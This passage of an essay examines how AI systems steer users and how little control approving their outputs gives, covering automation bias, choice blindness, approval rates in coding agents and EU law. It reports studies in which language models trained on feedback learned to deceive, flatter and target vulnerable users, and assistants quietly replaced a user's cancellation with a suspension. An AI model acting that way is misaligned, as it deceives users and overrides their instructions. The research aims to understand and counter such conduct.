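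The last task was a ten-round investment game. A participant could send some of 20 units to the adversary, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its goal was to equalise earnings, it narrowed the gap between the players. The same method can therefore help or exploit a user, depending on what it is rewarded for.

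These experiments are good evidence that software can discover effective tactics nobody taught it. In the first two tasks, however, the researchers rewarded the adversary for producing the choices or mistakes they wanted, so the experiments do not show steering emerging from a harmless goal. The tasks were also simple, and the results do not establish how many participants noticed the steering.

A later analysis, *Attractor Inversion*, uses smaller networks that are easier to interpret. It argues that such adversaries change the pattern people's choices tend to settle into, rather than pushing them one choice at a time. If so, an inspector would have to examine a whole schedule of rewards, because every reward could look normal on its own. The paper also proposes a way to audit for such schedules.

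### Language models trained for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to steering nobody requested. The researchers rewarded language models for users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, without telling them how to get it. Other language models simulated the users. In each cycle, the simulated users talked with the model and rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it to give more answers like those rated highly.

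The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training. At first it behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice to undecided users, but within a few cycles it learned harmful tactics in four settings.

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.
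- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the dangers.
- When users revealed political opinions, it agreed strongly, even with extreme views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting less extreme by giving only 2% of users this weakness. The model still learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not say that they were gullible. It encouraged them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. A company that checked average behaviour could easily miss the problem. The trained models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often hardly changed.

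Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and discouraged people from booking instead. A user can eventually discover that she has no ticket, but may never suspect that her assistant mentioned the weather at her destination to put her off booking.

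All this happened with horizons of only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. A system therefore doesn't need to plan far ahead when flattery or a lie is rewarded immediately. Most of these tactics exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, so they resemble the clickbait example more than the slow change in Mara's taste.

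The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues built the weaknesses into the simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They also admit that their simulation of undecided users was unrealistic, because anyone who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The study shows that a chatbot will find such weaknesses during training if they exist, but it does not measure how many real users have them or how often those users would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found in a laboratory study with human evaluators that training on feedback can teach models to make wrong answers look right. This is evidence of the same incentive in lower-stakes tasks.

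### Evidence from products in use

A public case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that many complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery.

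The episode shows that a company can release a flattering model without intending to, as OpenAI did. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update changed several things at once. The flattery was also crude enough for users to notice. Subtler steering would draw fewer complaints, so public scandals are a poor guide to how common it is.

Other evidence from real products concerns parts of the loop. Burr and colleagues describe advertising experiments by Matz and colleagues on 3.5 million people, in which messages matched to a person's personality got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised messages. This shows that personalised influence can work outside the laboratory, but the researchers matched the messages deliberately. Burr and colleagues also report that Facebook's news feed slightly reduced how much users saw from the other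 political side, though the make-up of their own networks limited this more. A narrower selection could change beliefs over time, but measuring the selection does not show that it did.

The difficult part is showing that a product changed what its users wanted, and that it did so because the change earned reward. A researcher would need to know the training objective, follow users for months and compare them with similar people whose feed or assistant worked differently. Companies hold most of that information and, as Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023, seldom let outsiders study deployed recommenders because the findings might damage their reputations.

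### Which preferences should count

Even complete data would not settle which values a device should serve when its user's values change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In another version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

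They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an agent should serve. The table applies them to Mara's ten evenings, treating her chance of accepting a dinner as a measure of how much she values it.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Result for Mara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each evening | Stew, 7.5 to 6.0 | Often rewards changing her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to every evening | Stew, 9.0 to 6.0 | Ignores her earlier objections |
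| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Salad, 6.0 to 4.0 | Can trap her in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the app | Salad, if her taste would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on each evening, but the app may not alter how her taste develops | Salad, on the same assumption | May leave the app little to do |
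| Myopic reward | Hers tonight, ignoring later evenings | Salad, 0.6 to 0.4 | Still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The one that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the declaration | Somebody has to justify the declaration |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every taste she could have, none of which may rate the app below inaction | Depends on what inaction means | May permit only inaction |

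The last rule again depends on the choice of baseline, in this case what counts as inaction. If inaction means a fixed menu that always offers the salad, then by Mara's original taste ten stews are worth 4.0 and the fixed menu 6.0, so the rule forbids the stews. If inaction means she gets no dinner, which is worth zero, ten stews are better than inaction by every taste, and the rule permits them.

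Serving a user's initial preferences works badly in some cases, even though it looks like the safest choice for Mara. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial preference encourages him to write, and he comes to hate the life that results. Initial preferences can also come from earlier influence. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will keep supplying them and may pull him back if he starts to lose interest.

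The mathematics also doesn't separate good influence from bad. Suppose option B is unsalted food, which tastes bland at first, and Mara downloaded the app to learn to like it. The probabilities are the same, so the planner still shows B for ten evenings, but now the change in her taste is what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues accept that the structure of a problem may not reveal which outcome is right, and they doubt that any single rule will suit every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But a friend who helps Mara get used to unsalted food has some idea of why she wants to, whereas an app rewarded only for acceptances would teach her to like whichever dish she would end up accepting more often.

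## How much control there is in approving what a device produces

Mara chose her assistant and its diet plan only once, but she approves an order every evening. Accepting or refusing what the device produces is the third power in the authority argument, and probably the one users exercise most. It gives Mara control only if she would refuse a dinner that was wrong for her, which depends on four things.

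- She has to know the alternatives. With the bean soup missing from her screen, she can compare the stew only with the other five dinners.
- She needs time to read the order before it ships.
- She has to be able to judge it. If the app calls a dish "low-salt", she must be able to find the salt content and know what the number means.
- She needs a real chance of refusing. If she turns down the stew at eight in the evening and the app offers it again under another name, or she goes without dinner, her refusal is not worth much.

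A person's ability to judge what a device produces can vary over time. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that vulnerability depends on a person's situation, so someone who was not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. Mara may read labels carefully on most days but hardly at all in the week her doctor changes her medication.

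One way to measure how much control approval gives users is to compare how often they accept sound outputs with how often they accept faulty ones. A user who checks effectively accepts most sound outputs and few faulty ones. If the two rates are nearly the same, the device would do much the same without her approval.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when Mara approves a "low-salt" stew although the ingredients include three stock cubes. In an error of omission, they miss something because the machine did not flag it. If Mara's blood pressure has been rising for two weeks and the app sends no alert, she may not notice. Her veto cannot prevent that error because the app has given her nothing to approve or reject.

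Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched several gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time, because they had to keep looking at the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

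Expertise makes people less likely to accept a device's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

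Chatbots produce similar results. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the source of the phrase "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning questions and let them consult a chatbot they had set to answer some questions wrongly. The 359 participants in one experiment opened the chat more than half the time, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. According to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, the 1,372 participants across all the experiments accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

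People followed right advice 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, which suggests that checking achieved little. The accuracy figures are more informative, because people who open a chat may be stuck and so have reason to take its answer. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore replaced correct answers that people would have reached alone. It also left them more confident than people without a chatbot.

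The same figures show why people might sensibly go on relying on a chatbot. If it is right with probability *p*, its users will get about (31 + 40*p*)% of the questions right, which is more than 46% as long as *p* is above 0.375. Almost any assistant worth selling would be right more often than that. Like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, a user can do well by accepting nearly everything and still have little control when the assistant is wrong.

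More time and better incentives do not seem to be enough to protect people from faulty advice. Shaw and Nave put some participants under time pressure, and paid others for correct answers and gave them feedback. Both conditions changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Mara's ability to explain why she approved the stew may not show that she chose it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues gave a reason for this doubt in a 2005 experiment published in *Science*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

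Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of those rounds, or about 26% counting every later sign of suspicion. In the other rounds, they usually defended a choice they had not made, and some cited details found only in the wrong photograph, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Johansson and Hall named the effect "choice blindness". When asked, most people who had missed every switch said they would notice one.

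The effect extends beyond faces. In a later experiment by the same group, 180 supermarket shoppers compared two jams or two teas, picked a favourite and were then asked to sample it again. The jars had a hidden second compartment, which let the experimenters switch the favourite for the other option. The shoppers noticed at most a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

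Critics dispute how much this shows. A participant may notice that something is odd but be too polite to accuse the experimenter of a trick, so the reported rates could understate how often people detect the switch. Participants may also have had only weak preferences between two strangers' faces, and so little reason to keep track of their choices. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but in some rounds an interviewer first helped the participant relive the moment of choosing in detail. Participants then detected about 80% of the switches, compared with about a third without the interview. People may therefore have better access to their choices than Johansson and Hall's figures suggest, provided that someone prompts them to use it.

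No app interviews its users this way before they tap. Mara may have had good reasons for her order, but given these experiments, a fluent explanation afterwards is weak evidence that she did. The experiments also suggest that if the order that shipped wasn't the one she meant to place, she might accept it and explain why she wanted it.

### A letter with a different decision in it

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested an AI assistant and used the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override her current instruction without her permission. Suppose Mara has told her assistant for months how much she values her diet plan, and then asks it to write to the company and cancel. The assistant writes a polite letter that pauses her subscription instead, and she sends it.

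In Yang's experiment, 360 Americans played investors in a start-up. Each worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the company to others, then sent it. After a large backer pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter saying so. The assistant gave each participant a scripted reply chosen at random. In one version, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment and kept it pending, without pointing out the change. The whole letter was on the screen, and participants could send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

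| How the assistant responded | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as instructed | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Swapped in a suspension letter | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Reopened the decision without citing their history | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
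| Reopened the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |

Participants who got the swapped letter were no more likely than those who got the right one to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. Counting only the letters sent would have shown almost no difference between the first two rows. Yang concludes that keeping the final choice over what an AI system writes "does not by itself establish control" over the action that follows.

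It is less clear whether the participants overlooked the swap, because they may have read the letter and liked it. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment and only 11 that they wanted to cancel. Those 11 clearly appear to have been misled, but people's final answers also differed from their letters in the group whose assistant obeyed. There, 26 of 60 people said they preferred suspension, and since only seven had sent nothing, at least 19 must have sent a cancellation and then reported wanting something else. The final question thus measured a preference that was easily changed, perhaps because no real money was involved. The letters are better evidence, because people who had just asked to cancel sent whichever decision the assistant put in front of them, and few asked for the change that would have corrected it.

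Real models sometimes make such swaps without being scripted to. Yang had six language models talk a founder through taking a company public, after which the founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 runs, the models wrote the requested email only 9 times. They withheld it 45 times, and 36 times they wrote one that delayed or paused the plan to go public instead. The results varied greatly between models, and Yang designed the conversations to create this conflict, so the numbers don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

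### What a 97% approval rate means

An agent that runs errands may ask for permission dozens of times an hour. Programmers were among the first to face this on a large scale, because coding agents change files and run commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

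Most of an agent's requests may well deserve approval, so a user who approves 97% of them could be checking carefully or not at all. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but she stops only about one harmful request on average.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse to approve a dangerous command. During a coding session in a test environment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt asking for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had none of their own work to lose, so a programmer protecting a real project might refuse more often. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline, since the stakes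 were low from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check.

The same users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, or leave more room for differences of taste. But a plan also states the agent's goal, which the user can compare with what she wanted, whereas a command's effects are often hard to see from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Such reports leave out the times when automatic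 approval did no harm.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching its work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

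This is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent no longer stops for permission. The figures show that many people keep watching, but they don't measure how many harmful actions those people catch.

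Programmers' accounts support both explanations of high approval rates. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. They also described agents that stayed inside their permitted folder but did more than asked. If a user refuses one request, an agent will normally look for another way to reach its goal, so the refusal may block only one method.

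People without a software background may check more carefully, at least in a short experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or about 40%. That is far better than the testers' record with dangerous commands, though these participants saw only 18 prompts each, and the actions were described in everyday language.

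### Approval in real conversations

Experimenters plant the faulty outputs, so their studies cannot show how often people hand over a decision they should have kept. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such decisions in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Because transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

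To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped to find common patterns.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

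Many of these users approved enthusiastically. Some asked for complete messages to partners or relatives, answered "perfect" and appeared to send them unchanged. In about 50 instances, users later said they regretted a message that Claude had drafted or coached, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still expressed those beliefs and no regret, so their later satisfaction is poor evidence that the approval served them. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since people defer to doctors for good reasons, and most who send a drafted message may be glad of the help.

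In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users may have been rating how the exchange felt before it had consequences. They may also want someone else to decide, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, a company that trained its assistant on such ratings could reward the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced in their simulations.

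Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product with its own models. The researchers reported results unfavorable to the company, which makes deliberate whitewashing unlikely. But outsiders cannot read the conversations, and the study covers only one company's users. The check on the model's ratings was also lenient. The model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counted as agreeing with a "severe" one.

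Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower limit, because people who regret a decision may never return to say so. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could make the estimates too high. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, about two-thirds of the cases it rated severe would be mistakes. In one visible error of this sort, the study's category for users who treated Claude as their master also included users who made Claude call them "Master".

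### Who takes the blame

A person who approves what a device does can be blamed for the result even if the approval gave them little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at suddenly taking over.

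The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona also fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Investigators found that Uber had stopped the car's software from braking hard in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to intervene, though the system was not designed to alert the driver. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company. The driver, whose phone had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault for not watching the road, but research on automation shows that people are bad at the job Uber had given her.

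Ben Green, who studies technology policy, applies a similar criticism to governments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to check what software recommends. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty software. They also shift blame for the software's errors from the agencies and companies that chose it to the staff who operate it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

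Green writes about officials who decide other people's cases, whereas Mara approves her own dinner. She cares more about the result than a tired caseworker might, and she can refuse without a supervisor asking why. But she has no training for the task, and no colleague will catch her mistakes. If the stew is too salty, the company can point to a record of her approving it 40 times. Green's demand for evidence seems fair here too. A company that uses its customers' approval to excuse a bad order should be able to show that customers can recognize a bad order.

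### Designs that make people check

Defenders of human approval can answer that these failures come from bad procedures and that better ones would help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Green would doubt that this works outside the laboratory, where people are often held accountable only after an accident.

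Another approach changes when people see a suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), gave 199 people a task very like Mara's. They looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to swap to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation beside the advice did, but they did not eliminate it. They helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may be least useful to people who rarely check suggestions.

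In Yang's experiment, when the assistant disagreed openly or asked permission to give its opinion, every letter that participants sent carried out their instruction, but few did when it hid its disagreement in the letter. However, far more participants sent nothing when the assistant was open. Some may have had useful second thoughts, and others may have let the matter drop because it had become tiresome. Yang suggests saving such interruptions for decisions important enough to justify them and marking any major departure from the user's instruction outside the document.

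Setting rules in advance protected people less well than approving every action separately, contrary to what Yan expected. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions the user hadn't requested, compared with about 60% when people approved every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the prompts came, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

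A company may also have little reason to adopt designs that make people rely less on bad advice. Buçinca and her co-authors found that people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that most reduced this reliance. If Mara had to name a dinner before her assistant showed its six suggestions, she might remember the bean soup, but she might also rate the app lower, and the company would earn fewer commissions.

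## Laws and designs meant to protect users' control

If a company would earn fewer commissions when customers check its suggestions, it needs some outside reason to help them check. Danaher considers whether competition could provide that reason. Apple markets itself as a protector of privacy, and a rival of Mara's app might likewise advertise that it never steers anyone. He isn't confident that competition would be enough, because many technology companies rely on advertising and have to influence people to make money. Legislators, philosophers and designers have proposed remedies for each of the three powers in the authority argument, but have tested few of these remedies on users.

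### Choosing a device and leaving it

In 2018, Danaher offered individuals a rule for weighing the number of options against the motives and power of a tool's maker. His later chapter adds two considerations, how much the goal matters and how hard it would be to reach without help. Mara has good reason to give up a little independence for help finding low-salt dinners among four thousand recipes, but she would have much less reason to let an app choose between two breakfast cereals. Danaher does not report any test of the rule.

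The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger propose a "right to be off", which Danaher describes as a right to live without having algorithmic tools foisted on you. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) distinguishes forced over-reliance, when people use a system because they would otherwise face exclusion, from passive over-reliance, when they are overconfident or tired of managing everything themselves. The right to be off addresses only forced over-reliance, so it would matter most to people who never freely chose a tool.

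The right to refuse remains an untested proposal, and its value would depend on the penalty for using it. If an insurer could still charge 400 more to drivers who refused its recording device, the right would change little. Danaher also suggests banning or limiting the coercive use of such tools in insurance, which would address the penalty directly. Neither measure would do much for Mara, who wants an assistant that doesn't steer her towards branded stew.

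Existing law helps her more with leaving. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask for the personal data she has provided in a form that another service can use. Once she has a copy of her blood-pressure readings, the company can't frighten her by threatening to erase them. She would have to ask early, since a company may take a month to reply.

Regulators have also acted against companies that make leaving difficult. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Regulators can inspect sign-up and cancellation screens fairly easily, but a ranking that differs for every customer and changes every evening would be much harder to inspect.

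### Setting the procedure

Danaher asks whether the law should encourage tools that act on the preferences users state and discourage tools that predict them, since he expects stated preferences to be closer to what people want on reflection. He doesn't propose a specific rule, and one would be difficult to draft because the same tool can do both. If Mara asks for "something cheap and quick", she has stated a preference, but the software still has to predict what she means.

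The EU's Digital Services Act already protects users' control to a small extent. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and very large ones must offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what such a choice might achieve. It moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

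The new procedure changed what people saw, but it wasn't clear that it served them better. Because the researchers assigned the feed, the result doesn't show how many people would choose it or keep using it. Time spent also fell, which could give a company a reason to hide such a setting behind three menus.

Danaher also suggests banning tools that adapt so fast that people cannot resist them. If Mara needs ten evenings to see through a trick, as in the earlier example, and the tool may change only once a month, the tricks would work on her only about a third of the time. But a speed limit would need exceptions. A navigation app has to react at once when a driver misses a turn, and Mara's assistant should respond immediately if she reports a nut allergy. A company could also get around the limit by preparing a thousand captions in advance and matching them to its customers, since no caption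 would change.

Danaher compares such a ban with earlier bans on subliminal advertising. EU law has a ban of that sort, and Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the Commission sees the AI Act's rule on manipulation as supporting it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because an inspector can check an advertisement frame by frame, while a fast-changing screen may look harmless at any one moment. No regulator seems to have tried a speed limit of this kind.

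### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act protects people's decisions, including the decision to accept what a device produces. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a practice is prohibited only if it meets every condition of the ban.

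| Condition | What the Act requires | The "failed week" caption |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, since the caption exploits Mara's tiredness |
| Distortion of behaviour | The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially | Met if the company's own tests show a large effect on orders |
| Impaired decision | The technique appreciably impairs her ability to decide in an informed way, and she decides as she otherwise would not have | Arguable, since she can still read the price and ingredients |
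| Significant harm | The practice causes significant harm to her, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on the stew |

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines require only that the system uses the techniques, not that a human intends to deceive. The word "purposefully" therefore does not seem to exempt the learned caption, which no employee wrote or saw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also says that the ban applies without an intention to manipulate. It adds that the Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that amendments from the European Parliament broadened it.

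Labelling the caption doesn't automatically make it lawful either, because the Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The Act is therefore closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues' on both intention and hiddenness.

Mara's case depends mostly on the harm condition. If the caption keeps leading her to buy a stew so salty that her blood pressure becomes dangerous, that would be significant physical harm, and the preamble recognises harm that builds up over time. If the stew is instead as healthy as the bean soup but costs three euros more, three euros is probably not significant harm. She loses as much control over her choice in both cases, because the company shows her the same caption when she is just as tired. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) likewise explains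 that the ban does not cover all dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure people. It covers only those that are likely to cause significant harm, with a plausible causal link between the design and the harm.

A company can therefore take away someone's independence in Raz's sense without breaking this rule. It could manipulate Mara into eating healthily every night. It could also dominate her by keeping the power to replace her diet plan at will, which requires no technique and may never distort a particular decision.

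The Act is harder to apply when many people each lose a little. If a million customers each pay three euros extra a month, they lose 36 million euros a year together. The Act covers harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that the total is significant, but a court might answer that no customer had suffered much. Whether the Act addresses Benn and Lazar's worry about influence that is weak on each person but strong on a population depends on how courts settle this.

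The high threshold is reasonable because fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and without a harm condition the ban might cover any advertisement that plays on a customer's mood. Other laws also cover lesser tricks. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. Its blacklist includes showing search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking. Mara's company does something similar, but her six dinners appear without a search.

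### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who supervise them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters clearly knew that a right to refuse isn't enough. But supervisors can stay aware of a bias without overcoming it. The article doesn't require evidence that supervisors catch a given share of the system's mistakes, so Green's objection to untested oversight applies here too.

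Mara would probably get no benefit from Article 14. Recommending dinners isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although her assistant might qualify if the company sold it as a medical device for controlling blood pressure. Pricing health insurance is on the list, so an insurer that used AI to set premiums from fitness data would have to arrange supervision, but by its own employees rather than the customers who wear the trackers.

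These duties are also not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Until the duties apply, there will be no record of how well Article 14 works.

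### Rules for platforms and humanlike services

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not they cause harm. The three-euro stew might well fail this test, but the article probably doesn't cover Mara's company. It applies to platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and her app sells dinners from its own catalogue. The article also excludes small companies and any practice that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers.

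The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to close some of these gaps. It would cover dark patterns, addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, among other practices. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. At the start of October 2026 the act was still a plan, and the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve any proposal before it became law.

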